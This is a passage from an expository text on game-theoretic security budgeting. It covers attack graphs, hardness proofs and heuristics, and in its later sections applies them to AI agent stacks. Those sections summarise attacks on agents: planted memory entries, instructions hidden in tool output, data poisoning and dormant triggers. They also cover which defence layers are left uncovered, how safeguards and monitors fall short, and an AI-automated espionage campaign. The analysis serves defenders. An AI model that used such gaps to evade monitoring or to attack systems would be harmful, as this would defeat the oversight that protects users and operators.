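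Marginal coverage is no longer enough to evaluate a plan either. If the defender tosses a separate coin for each stage, each branch still has a sensor half the time, but every route now succeeds with probability 0.25, which is half the attacker's previous best chance.

### Why the hidden game is hard

Lin and colleagues prove three NP-hardness results for the game with a hidden random placement.

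| Problem | Reduction from |
|---|---|
| Attacker's best route against a known mix of placements | Maximum cut |
| Defender's best placement against a known mix of routes | Maximum coverage |
| Best random plan for the defender to commit to | Knapsack |

The *maximum cut* problem is to divide the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Lin and colleagues give each vertex a stage, where a route puts the vertex in the upper or lower group by taking the upper or lower branch. For each edge, the defender's mix contains two placements of two sensors each. One lets the attacker through only if the edge's first vertex is in the upper group and its second is in the lower, and the other only if the groups are reversed. All placements are equally likely, so in a graph with m edges, a route's chance of success is the number of edges between the groups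 divided by 2m.

A triangle, for example, gives three stages and six placements. A route that takes the upper branch at every stage gets past none of the placements. A route that takes the upper branch at the first two stages and the lower branch at the third puts two edges between the groups, so it gets past two placements. No route does better, because no division of the triangle's vertices into two groups puts all three edges between them.

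The hardness depends on the defender randomizing over many placements. If the sensors are perfect and there are only a few placements, the attacker can check each group of placements for a route that avoids all their sensors. Six placements form only 64 groups, but each extra placement doubles the number.

In the maximum-coverage reduction, each possible sensor catches a set of routes, and the defender chooses a limited number of sensors to catch as many routes as possible. The 63% limit on approximation comes from this covering problem. Greedy selection reaches that limit here because the attacker's mix of routes is fixed.

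A game can be easy to solve even when finding a best response is hard. Xu gives an example in which every pair of n locations is joined by a link, a guard at a location protects all its links, and every link is equally valuable. Finding the best guard positions against an arbitrary pattern of attacks is NP-hard, by reduction from vertex cover. But because the game is symmetric, the defender does best by choosing the guarded locations uniformly at random. With five locations and two guards, this protects each of the ten links with probability 0.7.

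Lin and colleagues therefore needed a separate proof for the defender's random plan. This proof uses the knapsack construction described earlier, so on its own it shows only weak hardness.

Stronger evidence comes from a related game in which the defender also has to move along a path, as a patrol does. *Layered Graph Security Games* (Černý, Ling and colleagues, 2024) reports, by reduction from 3-SAT, that finding an equilibrium is NP-hard even if the attacker's prize is always 1.

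### Caught once or caught repeatedly

Černý and colleagues also identify a version that is easy to solve. Suppose a patrol chooses the upper or lower side at random and stays on it for both stages. An attacker who also stays on one side meets the patrol twice half the time and never the other half. An attacker who switches sides meets the patrol exactly once. Either way, the attacker meets the patrol once on average.

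If the attacker is fined at each meeting with the defender, staying on one side and switching sides are equally good choices. If the first meeting ends the attack, staying succeeds half the time and switching always fails. Černý and colleagues contrast a speeding driver, who can be fined again later, with a drunk driver, whom the police arrest.

If the attacker is fined each time it meets the patrol, the expected penalty is a sum over pairs of steps. Each term multiplies the probability that the attacker takes one step, the probability that the patrol takes the other, and the fine if they meet there. The expected penalty therefore depends only on the probability that each player takes each step. These probabilities form a flow through the network, so a linear program of polynomial size can find the equilibrium even when there are exponentially many routes.

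If one detection ends the attack, the order and combination of steps matter, and even finding a best response can be NP-hard. This version fits most intrusions better, since a security team that detects an attacker will usually try to remove them. The easy version, in which the attack continues after a detection, might suit an attacker who loses one stolen account each time but can continue with others.

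### Solving a small game and enlarging it

When both sides have too many options to list, researchers often use the *double-oracle method*. It begins with a few options for each player and repeats these steps:

1. Solve the *restricted game*, in which the players may use only the options on their lists.
2. Find each player's best response in the full game to the other player's current strategy.
3. Add any response that improves on the current result, and stop if neither player has one.

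If the best responses are exact, the final strategies are an equilibrium of the full game, because neither player can gain by switching to an option left off the lists.

To see how this works in the two-stage example, suppose the defender must watch one branch at each stage, which always leaves exactly one of the four routes open. The program might begin with a placement that leaves the upper-upper route open and an attacker who takes it. The defender's best response is to move the sensors so that only the lower-lower route is open, and the attacker then adds that route. With two options each, both players choose evenly and the attacker succeeds half the time, which is the coin toss from Lin and colleagues' example.

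The defender can still improve by adding a placement that leaves open only a mixed route, which the attacker is not yet using. The attacker then adds that route, and the attacker's chance of success in the next balanced game is one third. After the players add the last placement and route to their lists, the chance is one quarter and neither player can improve.

The method had to list every option here, but in larger games it often stops much sooner. Černý and colleagues ran a similar method on street maps and parks and found that the equilibria used only a tiny fraction of the available routes. Target values and the network's shape often affected the running time more than the network's size did.

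Each round still requires computing two best responses. Černý and colleagues use integer programs for both, and *GUARD* (2025), a set of benchmark games, uses them for the defender's best response. These programs can take exponential time in the worst case, but an exact response lets the defender check the current plan. If the attacker's best response to that plan succeeds with probability 0.5, no route gives the attacker a better chance.

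### RADAR and RGR

Lin and colleagues replace the exact responses with heuristics. Their method for choosing sensors, RADAR, starts with the strongest sensor on every edge, even if this exceeds the budget or another limit. It then downgrades sensors one at a time, preferring changes that do most to bring the plan within the limits for the least loss of payoff. Once the plan is within the limits, RADAR repeatedly makes the best available upgrade or exchange between edges until none helps.

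RADAR was compared with exhaustive search for a visible placement in 3,500 cases on networks of four to eight nodes. The gap is how far the defender's payoff falls below the best possible payoff, as a percentage of the range between the defender's best and worst payoffs.

| Method | Found the optimum | Mean gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 47.3% | 3.64% | 48.36% |
| Downgrading only | 23.1% | 8.71% | 75.47% |
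| Greedy buying from nothing | 14.4% | 42.85% | 77.99% |

Greedy buying probably does badly because, as with the AI assistant's filters, a sensor on one route is worth little while another route remains open. RADAR avoids this problem by starting with every route guarded.

RADAR's average loss was low, but some results were poor, and in the worst case it lost almost half the possible range. These networks are also too small to need a heuristic. Even on those with eight nodes, exhaustive search took an average of 69 milliseconds, compared with 0.6 for RADAR.

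For the game with hidden placements, Lin and colleagues combine RADAR with restricted games in a method called RGR, which generates new placements with RADAR and new routes with two shortcuts. One shortcut finds the attacker's best route against each placement in the defender's mix, but this can miss the route that is best on average. For example, the defender might choose between two placements with equal probability. One route might always beat the first placement and never the second, another might do the opposite, and a third might succeed 90% of the time against both. The third route is best on average, but the shortcut misses it because it is not the best against either placement.

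The other shortcut averages the length of each step over the placements and takes the shortest routes. This can find compromises, but it fails on the two-stage example, where every branch has a perfect sensor half the time. Every average length is therefore infinite, and the shortcut cannot rank the four routes. RGR therefore combines both sets of routes and calculates the true chance of success for each route.

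In 1,000 tests where Lin and colleagues could check the answer, the best routes against individual placements included the attacker's best response about 54% of the time. The combined list, with up to eight routes per target from the averaging method, included it 99.2% of the time.

The defender's payoffs under RGR differed from those in the complete game by an average of 0.466% of the payoff range for simultaneous play and 0.433% for Stackelberg play. The largest differences were 15.69% and 4.34%. Some of the difference in simultaneous play may come from the two calculations selecting different equilibria.

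These comparisons also stop at eight nodes. On random networks with ten nodes, where no exact answers were available, RGR finished all 100 Stackelberg games but only 87 of the 100 simultaneous ones. RGR stops when its heuristics find nothing to add or when it reaches its round limit, and neither proves that the result is optimal. An attacker might have a better route that RGR never considered, so a defender should test the final plan with an exact search where possible.

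### Attacks that spread

*Defending against Contagious Attacks on a Network with Resource Reallocation* (Bai, Lin and colleagues, 2020) studies attacks that spread from the component they hit to every component within a fixed number of connections. The defender divides a fixed amount of protection among the components to minimise the loss from the worst attack. The defender loses a component's value if an attack reaches it and its protection is below that component's threshold.

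The defender can protect the most valuable components first if attacks do not spread, but the problem is NP-hard if attacks spread by even one connection. The proof reduces vertex cover to this problem. Each vertex becomes a component worth 1 that needs one unit of protection, and each edge becomes a component worth 0, connected to the components for its two endpoints. An attack on an edge's component reaches both endpoints, so the defender must protect at least one endpoint of every edge to keep the loss to 1.

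For example, suppose a company has three databases, and each pair shares a service account that has no value of its own. With one unit of protection, two databases remain exposed, and an attacker who takes over the account they share causes a loss of 2. With two units, only one database remains exposed, so the loss is at most 1.

If the defender cannot protect every vertex in this construction, the loss is either 1 or 2, so an algorithm that always came within a factor of less than 2 of the optimum would have to find the optimum. Bai and colleagues conclude that guaranteeing any ratio below 2 is NP-hard. The defender can divide protection as finely as they like, but a component gets no benefit until its protection reaches a threshold, so divisible spending loses its usual advantage.

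Complete protection is easier to plan. If no attack may cause any loss, every component with value must reach its threshold, so the defender does not have to choose which components to leave exposed. Linear programming can then determine in polynomial time whether the available protection is enough.

This is true even if the defender can move some protection between neighbours after seeing where the attack begins. On a random network of 200 nodes, moving protection reduced the amount needed for complete safety from 1,037 units to 587. On a network of US airports, it saved only one unit out of 341. When there is too little protection to prevent every loss, even finding the best way to move it after a known attack is NP-hard.

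Bai and colleagues also give an algorithm that, with R units, guarantees a loss at most twice the lowest possible with R/2 units. It solves a linear program with half the budget, in which components can be partly protected, and then doubles all the protection. Components that were at least half protected now reach their thresholds. The others had already lost more than half their value in the linear program, so counting them as complete losses at most doubles the total loss. If the Unique Games Conjecture is true, no polynomial-time algorithm can improve both factors of 2.

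The table shows the worst loss in tests where attacks spread by two connections and the defender had half the protection needed to bring every component to its threshold. The approximation includes an extra search for better rounding.

| Network | Nodes | Greedy | Approximation | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 200 | 278 | 107 | 69 |
| US airports | 221 | 178.7 | 204.3 | 170.3 |
| Facebook | 600 | 188 | 58 | 51 |
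| Twitter | 1,000 | 302 | 55 | 53 |

Greedy protection of the most valuable nodes worked well for the airports because a few cities were worth far more than the rest. It did badly in the social networks, where all nodes had the same value. The exact solution for the Facebook network took more than five hours, and the approximation took 42 minutes.

### When spreading damage can be calculated in advance

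In *Computing Optimal Security Strategies for Interdependent Assets*, Letchford and Vorobeychik (2012) keep the problem easy by assuming that defending a component affects only direct attacks on it. Once an attacker has broken in somewhere, the damage spreads along each connection with a fixed probability, whatever protection the other components have.

A program can then calculate the expected damage from breaking into each component before planning begins. It simulates the spread many times from each starting point and adds the average damage elsewhere to the component's own value. The standard linear programs can use these totals as if the targets were independent.

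Suppose a mail server is worth 1 and a database is worth 10, and a break-in at the mail server spreads to the database half the time. The mail server's full value to an attacker is then 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6. With one team to protect them, the best plan covers the database with probability 0.625 and the mail server with probability 0.375, as in the earlier example with losses of 10 and 6. The expected loss is 3.75.

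A defender who ignored the connection would value the mail server at only 1 and cover the database about 91% of the time. The defender would expect to lose 0.91, but an attacker who knew about the connection would attack the mail server and raise the expected loss to 5.45.

Letchford and Vorobeychik prove that ignoring the connections can make the result worse by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of components. For example, suppose a hub is worth nothing itself, but an attack on it always spreads to n components worth 1 each. A defender with one team can keep the loss to at most 1 by always guarding the hub, but a defender who ignored the connections would leave the hub unguarded and lose n.

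Letchford and Vorobeychik's method handled a map of internet connections with 6,474 nodes in less than an hour, including the simulations. When they let the defender choose the best protection, networks with a few highly connected hubs suffered about the same losses as more uniform ones until protection became expensive, because the defender concentrated on the hubs. Earlier studies, by contrast, had found networks with hubs especially vulnerable to targeted attacks.

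Their assumption suits an office network whose protection mostly faces outward, but is a poor fit for defence in depth, where inner layers exist to stop an attacker who has passed the outer ones. *Securing interdependent assets* (Vorobeychik and Letchford, 2015) extends the approach to a more general model. It uses diminishing returns in the attacker's problem and a local search, and reports nearly optimal results and much better scaling than an exact method.

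### Owners who leave protection to others

In the models so far, one defender controls the whole budget. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, study what happens when each owner decides separately whether to pay for protection. Their main example is airlines that screen the bags their own passengers check in but not those transferred from other airlines. An airline that pays for screening can still lose a plane to a bomb in a transferred bag that another airline failed to screen.

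In their numerical example, protection costs each of two owners 185 and a breach costs 1,000. An unprotected owner has a 20% chance of a breach through its own system and exposes the other owner to a 10% chance of one. A second breach does no further damage, so if neither owner invests, each expects to lose 200 + 0.8 × 100 = 280. The table gives expected costs, with the first owner's cost first.

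| | Owner 2 invests | Owner 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner 1 invests** | 185, 185 | 285, 200 |
| **Owner 1 does not** | 200, 285 | 280, 280 |

If the other owner invests, investing is worthwhile because it costs 185 and avoids an expected loss of 200. If the other owner does not, investing raises an owner's expected cost from 280 to 285, because the risk from the neighbour remains. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both owners invest and one where neither does. Each owner's expected cost is 95 higher when neither invests than when both do.

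A small subsidy can lead both owners to invest. If one owner receives a subsidy of 6, protection costs that owner 179, which is worth paying whatever the other does. The other owner then has a protected neighbour and invests without a subsidy. Kunreuther and Heal call this tipping, and also discuss insurance, liability, fines, inspections and regulation as ways to cause it.

At a higher price, the equilibrium in which both owners invest disappears. If protection cost 250, each owner would save 50 by not investing when the other did, so neither would invest and each would expect to lose 280. Both would be better off if a contract or regulation required them to invest. The same is true at any price between 200 and 280.

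The number of owners matters most when a single unprotected system can infect many others. Suppose an owner has 20 unprotected neighbours, each with an independent 10% chance of causing a breach. The owner escapes them all with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so protection worth 200 to an isolated owner is worth only about 24 to this one. By contrast, in the airline example a dangerous bag goes to only one other airline, so adding airlines hardly changes the incentive.

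Kunreuther and Heal assume that the chance of an attack does not depend on what the owners do. A deliberate attacker may avoid protected owners and target their neighbours, which gives each owner another reason to invest. Chan, Ceyko and Ortiz (2012), in *Interdependent defense games*, add such an attacker to the model and give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds every equilibrium for one class of these games.

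### Several owners on one attack graph

Abdallah, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs*, combine separate owners and attack routes in one model. Each owner is responsible for certain components and has a fixed budget, which it can spend on any step in the graph, even to protect other owners' components. For each component, an attacker takes the route most likely to succeed. Each owner tries to minimise the sum, over its own components, of that route's chance of success multiplied by the loss from a successful attack.

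Spending is divisible in this model, and each unit of money cuts the attacker's chance of success at a step by the same proportion. An owner can therefore find its best response by convex optimisation. Abdallah and colleagues prove that an equilibrium in which no owner randomises always exists, although there may be more than one.

Some equilibria waste much of the money. Suppose two owners each have one component and one unit to spend, and an attacker has to pass through a shared gateway before taking a separate step to either component. Each step starts with length zero, and each unit spent on it adds 1. If both owners pay for the gateway, both routes have length 2 and the risk to each component is 14%. If each pays for its separate step, both routes have length 1 and the risk is 37%. Neither owner can reduce its risk by moving its money to the gateway, so the worse plan is also an equilibrium.

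Abdallah and colleagues also consider owners who misjudge probabilities. People tend to overestimate low probabilities and underestimate high ones, which the paper represents by replacing each true probability p with

$$w(p)=\exp\bigl[-(-\log p)^{\alpha}\bigr]$$

where α is between 0 and 1, and α = 1 means no distortion. An owner with a lower α in effect raises the length of each step to the power α before adding the lengths together. The first unit of spending on a step then appears to help more than later units, so the owner spreads the money over too many steps.

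Suppose a single owner has 3 units to protect two components behind the same gateway. The best plan is to spend all 3 on the gateway, which protects both components and reduces the risk to 5%. An owner with α = 0.5 would instead spend 2 units on the gateway and 0.5 on each separate step. To this owner, this split seems to reduce the risk from 18% to 12%, but it raises the true risk from 5% to 8%.

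When a system has several owners, the same bias can help someone else. If both owners in the two-owner example spend only on their own steps and one has α = 0.5, that owner will move half a unit to the gateway. This leaves its own risk at 37% but lowers its neighbour's to 22%. Abdallah and colleagues likewise find that owners who judge probabilities correctly can benefit from owners who do not.

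## AI deployment stacks as allocation problems

AI agents, language models that plan tasks and carry them out with software tools, have more parts than the assistant in the running example. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers and divides an agent and its surroundings into seven layers.

| Layer | Contents | Possible attack step | Possible safeguard |
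|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | The trained model | Exploit a weakness left by training | Safety training |
| Cognitive | Plans and reasoning for the current task | Mislead the plan | Checks on the plan |
| Memory | Stored notes and retrieved documents | Plant a false entry | Limits on who can write |
| Tool execution | Calls to databases, browsers and other software | Hide instructions in a tool's output | Sandboxing (running tools in isolation) |
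| Coordination | Messages between agents | Send a false message | Signed messages |
| Ecosystem | Third-party tools, packages and model files | Supply a malicious package | Checks on where software comes from |
| Governance | Logs and oversight | Act without leaving a clear record | Monitoring and human review |

Chu groups components by function rather than by stage of attack. An attack can begin in almost any layer and skip most of the others, so an attacker doesn't have to get through all seven layers. The list also leaves out some routes to the same data, such as the credential route, in which a thief uses an employee's login and never touches the agent. A defender has to add these routes to the list, along with the servers that host the system. Different companies often own the model, the tools and the servers, which can lead to the conflicts between separate owners described earlier.

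### Steps, targets and safeguards

In *Agents of Chaos*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) collected 284 attacks and 452 safeguards from 98 sources. They describe an attack on an agent as a series of stages. The attacker inserts content, and the agent comes across it, treats it as an instruction or a fact, and takes a harmful action. The effect may persist or spread. Each stage becomes one or more steps in the attack graph.

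Some attacks take effect long after the attacker inserts the content. Of the 34 attacks on memory and document retrieval in the review, 31 take effect when the agent recalls the stored content. Suppose an attacker planted an entry in the AI assistant's memory that led it to make a harmful database request weeks later. The attack graph would need an extra position for "false entry stored", but the delay would not otherwise matter. The route has three steps (writing, recall and the gateway), and the defender can put a safeguard at any of them.

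The targets are the harmful outcomes, such as stolen records, an unauthorised payment or lasting control of the agent. One agent usually has several such targets. Unauthorised action is an aim of 52 of the 70 attacks on tools, and lasting control is an aim of 15 of the 34 attacks on memory.

It can be hard to decide which step a safeguard affects. Two people on Truong-Le's team independently classified 154 safeguards by the part of the system each one acts on, and they agreed on only 41% of them.

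Most safeguards also weaken an attack without stopping it. The review records 660 links between a safeguard and an attack it is meant to counter. Researchers had tested 278 of these links, and the safeguard left the attack little chance of success in only 32. The minimum-cut method, which assumes that each safeguard blocks its step completely, will therefore seldom fit an AI system.

### Money, delay and refused requests

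A single number is often not enough to describe the resources a security layer uses. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured how much time guardrails add to a harmless task for an agent that acts in a simulated physical environment. A system of fixed rules added almost no time, and small models trained to recognise unsafe requests added 0.12 to 0.60 seconds. A guardrail in which several models debate each instruction added 9.72 seconds, and one that reasons about every action added 22.81 seconds.

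Safeguards also refuse legitimate requests. Chu notes that a defence that stops 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 40% of normal behaviour would be useless in practice, and that most published tests omit the false-alarm rate. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), a design for screening prompts before they reach a model, sets explicit limits on delay and false alarms.

With several kinds of cost, the defender's problem becomes

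$$\min_S R(S)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in S}c_i\le B,\quad \sum_{i\in S}t_i\le D,\quad \prod_{i\in S}(1-f_i)\ge 1-\phi$$

where t_i is the delay that safeguard i adds, f_i is the share of legitimate requests it refuses, and D and φ are the limits on each. The formula assumes that every request passes through the safeguards one after another and that their mistakes are independent. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so refusals become another budget.

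An additional budget, such as a cap on refused legitimate requests, can change the best portfolio. In the running example, spending 9 units bought all four safeguards and reduced the risk to 0.2. Suppose the two filters each refuse 3% of legitimate requests, gateway approval refuses 1%, and the company will accept at most 5% in total. All four safeguards would refuse almost 7%, so the company can't use them all. The lowest achievable risk is then 0.4, which gateway approval and the hardware key provide for 5 units, so spending more does not help.

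Dynamic programming still works on a single route, but the table needs an entry for every combination of remaining budgets. If money, delay and refusals each have 100 units, that is a million entries per safeguard, instead of 100 for a single budget. Delay doesn't enlarge the table if all the filters run at the same time, because the total delay is then that of the slowest filter, and the defender can drop any filter that exceeds the limit on its own.

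Placing defences selectively can also reduce their overhead. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) finds that adding defences without regard to context slows the agent or makes it less useful, and recommends concentrating them on its most critical sequences of actions. The measurements needed to decide where to place them are often incomplete. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), studies of how defences affect an agent's usefulness tend to pay less attention to delay.

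### Attackers who respond to the defences

Planning is easier if attackers do not react to the defences, because greedy selection then comes with a guarantee. This assumption is less convincing now that AI can automate much of an attack. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which an AI agent automated major stages of the attacks. Chu puts the automated share at 80% to 90%.

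Automation makes it easier for an attacker to keep trying routes until one works, so worst-case risk is the safer measure. Published test results may overstate how well safeguards work against such an attacker. Chu notes that most evaluations use a fixed attack, and that defences typically do worse against an attacker who can probe the system and adjust.

### Can a safeguard detect an attack in another layer?

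Chu argues that it can't if it sees only its own layer and the attack is confined to another, and states this as a theorem. Let X_i be everything observable in layer i. Suppose a safeguard decides whether to raise an alarm from X_i alone, and an attack in another layer leaves the probability distribution of X_i unchanged. Then

$$\Pr(\text{alarm}\mid\text{attack})=\Pr(\text{alarm}\mid\text{no attack})$$

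because the safeguard has nothing to react to. For example, a filter that looks for unusual wording in prompts cannot inspect the numerical vectors in a memory store. In the allocation model, a safeguard like this leaves the attacker's whole chance of success on the route.

The theorem is correct, but few complete attacks meet its conditions. An attack that plants a false memory to steal records must eventually produce a database request, which changes what the tool layer can observe. The gateway may catch that request even though it never inspected the memory. Chu's main text describes an attack that introduces its content in only one layer, but the proof also requires every other layer to look the same afterwards.

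Many safeguards also cover more than one layer. Chu sorts defences into 15 classes, and five, including human review and input and output filtering, cover two layers each. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that the layers of agent systems are not yet well defined, so it may be unclear where one ends and the next begins. The theorem also covers only alarms, but a sandbox can limit the damage from an attack without detecting it.

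Chu concludes from the theorem that an attacker can exploit any undefended layer. In an attack graph, this is true only if some route through that layer also avoids the safeguards elsewhere. The credential route was open because none of the other three safeguards acted on any of its steps.

Chu also sorts attacks into four classes by how long they take to have an effect: at once, later in the same session, in a later session, and *drift or dormant*. The last class includes gradual changes in behaviour and hidden triggers in the trained model. The seven layers and four time classes make a grid of 28 cells. The table shows how many of the 15 classes of defence are claimed to cover each cell.

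| Layer | At once | Same session | Later session | Drift or dormant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cognitive | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Memory | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Tool execution | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Coordination | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ecosystem | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Governance | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Seven cells have no claimed defence. Chu says that three of these contain documented attacks, but the survey's own classification suggests that at least five do. The survey places six papers in the foundation layer's dormant cell, and a study of hidden triggers in both that cell and the one before it. Chu classified all the papers alone and does not claim that any count is accurate to better than one paper.

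The gaps therefore roughly show where research is missing, but they do not show that an attacker could get through a particular system. A cell with a defence may not be safe either, because the table counts claimed defences. None of the ten security benchmarks in the survey tests attacks that take effect in a later session, through drift, or through dormant triggers.

### Which hardness results carry over

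No proof about the complexity of defending an AI stack as such appears to have been published by early December 2026. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) analyzes a game between an attacker and a defender, but its result concerns the effects of an AI sharing advice publicly. It proves that finding a minimax strategy is P-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in P. P-hardness is a much weaker property than NP-hardness and suggests only that parallel computing would not speed up the calculation much.

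The general results still apply to AI systems that have the features used in their proofs, the most important of which is shared safeguards. Truong-Le and colleagues' 660 links involve only 452 safeguards, so some safeguards must counter more than one attack.

When one purchase can protect several components, the problem can be hard even with only two layers. Suppose every route passes through one filter and then one tool server, and securing a software library protects every filter and server that uses it. If the filter and the server on each route use different libraries, the defender must secure at least one of the two libraries on every route, which is the vertex cover problem again. Sharing libraries can still lower the cost of the best portfolio, because the defender secures each library only once.

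Chu's grid gives a small real example of the same kind of problem. Suppose a defender wants at least one class of defence in each of the 21 cells that have any. Eight of the 15 classes are enough:

- safety training
- interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings
- limits on access to memory
- rules that stored memories must satisfy
- human review
- authentication between agents
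- detection of collusion between agents
- sandboxing

The defender needs at least eight classes of defence, because eight of the cells each need a different class. One of these cells is for attacks on reasoning that take effect at once, which only interpretability tools cover. A computer could also confirm the minimum by checking all 32,768 combinations. However, Chu warns that in practice interpretability tools are useful mainly against attacks that take effect at once. If they cover only those, the defender needs a ninth class, behavioural monitoring, and an eighth cell becomes empty.

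The allocation problem would be easier if every attack and safeguard stayed within a single layer, with one attack route per layer. For any target risk, the defender could then find the cheapest safeguards that meet it in each layer separately and add up the costs. This would require solving seven knapsack problems, which dynamic programming handles well when the numbers are small.

The hardness of protecting several connected targets carries over to teams of agents that hold valuable data and exchange messages. If an attacker strikes every agent they can reach, and the defender can monitor only some of the connections, choosing which agents to save is NP-hard. The problem becomes easy if only the most valuable reachable agent matters and the monitors never miss an attack. Lin and colleagues prove that if the defender hides the monitors and places them at random, finding the best random plan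 for the general problem is also NP-hard.

Indivisible costs matter too, but less. A company usually has to install a filter or a sandbox as a whole, so allocating the budget is a knapsack problem even on a single route, but dynamic programming can usually solve it. Some AI safeguards are divisible, since a company can buy any number of hours of human review or send any fraction of conversations to a monitoring model.

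The model also assumes that safeguards work independently, but several filters that run on the same foundation model may fail together. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) describes a similar danger for large groups of agents.

### Choosing models and hosting under a budget

The closest published hardness proof concerns the cost of running AI models and does not involve an attacker. *Cost-Optimal Foundation Model Deployment Portfolio for Transportation Management* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a traffic control centre that uses AI for several functions. For each function, the centre picks a model and decides whether to pay a provider per query or run the model on graphics processors (GPUs) it owns or rents. It aims to minimise monthly cost while meeting minimum standards for quality, speed and safety.

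The proof is a reduction from knapsack. Each item of weight w and value v becomes a function for which the centre can either run a model on w of its own GPUs or pay a provider v more per month. With B GPUs available, the cheapest plan uses them for the most valuable set of items that fits.

This reduction shows only weak hardness, but the general problem is harder because several functions can share one model. Suppose only models on the centre's own GPUs meet the quality standards, each model is good enough for some functions, and all models cost the same. Finding the smallest set of models that includes a suitable one for every function is then the hitting set problem.

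Cheng and colleagues' case study has five functions and 19 options, which allow only 720 combinations. The cheapest acceptable plan costs $34 a month, 97% less than using only closed commercial models. The cheapest option for spotting dangerous events on the road costs less than $1 a month, but the centre cannot use it because it misses 11% of them and the limit is 10%. The quality and safety figures are illustrative.

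A defender who pays for hosting and safeguards from the same budget has to solve this problem as part of a larger one. The larger problem is therefore at least as hard, but for reasons unrelated to security.

### Allocating audits, reviewers and models

Reviewers can move between tasks, so a defender can assign them at random, as in a Stackelberg security game. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using these games at three stages of a language model's life cycle. The paper is a research agenda with no new theorems or experiments, and it lists difficulties for each stage.

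| Stage | What the defender allocates | What the attacker chooses | Difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Audits of training data | Which data to corrupt | Estimating the harm from each corrupted example; people who collude; attackers who can observe some of the audits |
| Evaluation | Human experts and weaker models that test for failures | A field with little testing, such as law or medicine | Measuring rare but severe harm; reviewers who make different kinds of mistakes; tasks with several dependent parts; little data on attackers |
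| Deployment | Models of different ability and cost | A task given to a weak model | Unknown and changing failure rates; an open-ended range of tasks; decisions in real time |

Auditing matters because an attacker may not need to corrupt much data. Kim and colleagues cite research in which about 250 corrupted examples were enough to affect a model during its initial training. In other research, corrupting 1% to 5% of the human judgements used in later training noticeably changed the model's answers. The attacker corrupts the data before any audit, but the defender can commit to an audit policy before the attacker acts. If the policy always checks the same kinds of data, an attacker who learns this can corrupt the rest, so Kim and colleagues recommend randomising the policy.

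At the evaluation and deployment stages, the attacker can represent a person or uncertainty about where the model will fail. Treating this uncertainty as an attacker is cautious, because ordinary failures do not shift to whichever field has the fewest reviewers.

The earlier results show that the defender can find the best randomized plan in polynomial time if each reviewer tests one field at a time, even if reviewers have different qualifications. The problem is NP-hard if reviewers with different qualifications must take fixed bundles of fields, if there are several types of attacker with different aims, or if one attacker can corrupt several sources of training data at once. Tasks with dependent parts cause a further problem because the usual linear programs assume that targets are independent.

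Assigning models to tasks can also be hard when a strong model has limited capacity and tasks need different amounts of it. The defender's best response to a known pattern of attacks is to give the strong model the most valuable set of tasks that fits, and finding that set is a knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. Xu showed that solving a game is computationally equivalent to finding the defender's best response, so solving the zero-sum game is NP-hard too.

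### Spending on discovery and repair

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) treats all spending as divisible, which makes the allocation problem easy to solve. In its model, an attacker and a defender race to find a vulnerability. The defender can spend money on automated testing, human testers and incident response. Both kinds of testing raise m, the rate at which the defender finds and fixes vulnerabilities before an attack, so the defender needs only the cheaper of the two. Incident response raises μ, the rate at which the defender repairs the system after a break-in. The three spending decisions therefore reduce to choosing m and μ.

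The attacker sees both rates and decides how much effort a to spend on searching, at a cost of c per unit. Let r be how quickly a unit of effort finds the vulnerability, and v what the attacker gains per unit of time after breaking in. The attacker maximises

$$\frac{v}{\mu}\cdot\frac{ra}{ra+m}-ca$$

The second fraction is the chance of winning the race, and 1/μ is how long a break-in lasts on average. When the attacker responds in the best way, the probability of a break-in is

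$$p=\max\left\{0,\ 1-\sqrt{\frac{m\mu}{\theta}}\right\},\qquad \theta=\frac{vr}{c}$$

If mμ is at least θ, searching is not worthwhile and the attacker gives up. The defender chooses m and μ to minimise spending plus expected loss. This total is convex in the two rates, and Majumdar and Chavan derive conditions that identify the best plan.

In their illustrative example, both rates start at 1, r and c are also 1, the attacker gains 4 per unit of time and the defender loses 8. Without further spending, the probability of a break-in is 50%. The best plan depends on what it costs to raise each rate by one unit:

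- If raising the discovery rate costs at least 2 and raising the repair rate at least 6, the defender should spend nothing more and accept the risk.
- If discovery costs at most 1 or repair at most 0.25, the defender should spend just enough to deter the attacker.
- At other prices, the defender should improve discovery, repair or both, but the attacker will keep trying.

For example, if discovery costs 1.5 and repair costs 2, the best rates are 1.089 and 1.633. The probability of a break-in falls to one third, and the defender's total cost falls from 4 to about 3.03.

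Majumdar and Chavan also vary the cost of attack, with discovery at 0.6 and repair at 1.2. The table compares the best plan with one that can improve only discovery. Break-in time is the expected time under attacker control, counting cases with no break-in as zero.

| Attacker's cost per unit of effort | Best plan | Break-in time | Break-in time if only discovery can improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | Faster repair only | 0.30 | 0.79 |
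| 0.25 | Both | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 0.6 | Both, enough to deter | 0 | 0 |
| 4 or more | No extra spending | 0 | 0 |

When attacks are very cheap, deterrence costs more than it is worth, and the defender does better to spend on shortening break-ins. At an attack cost of 0.25, deterrence and faster repair both leave a 58% chance of a break-in, but faster repair cuts the expected length of a break-in by more than half. If automation makes attacks cheaper, defenders may have to rely more on incident response.

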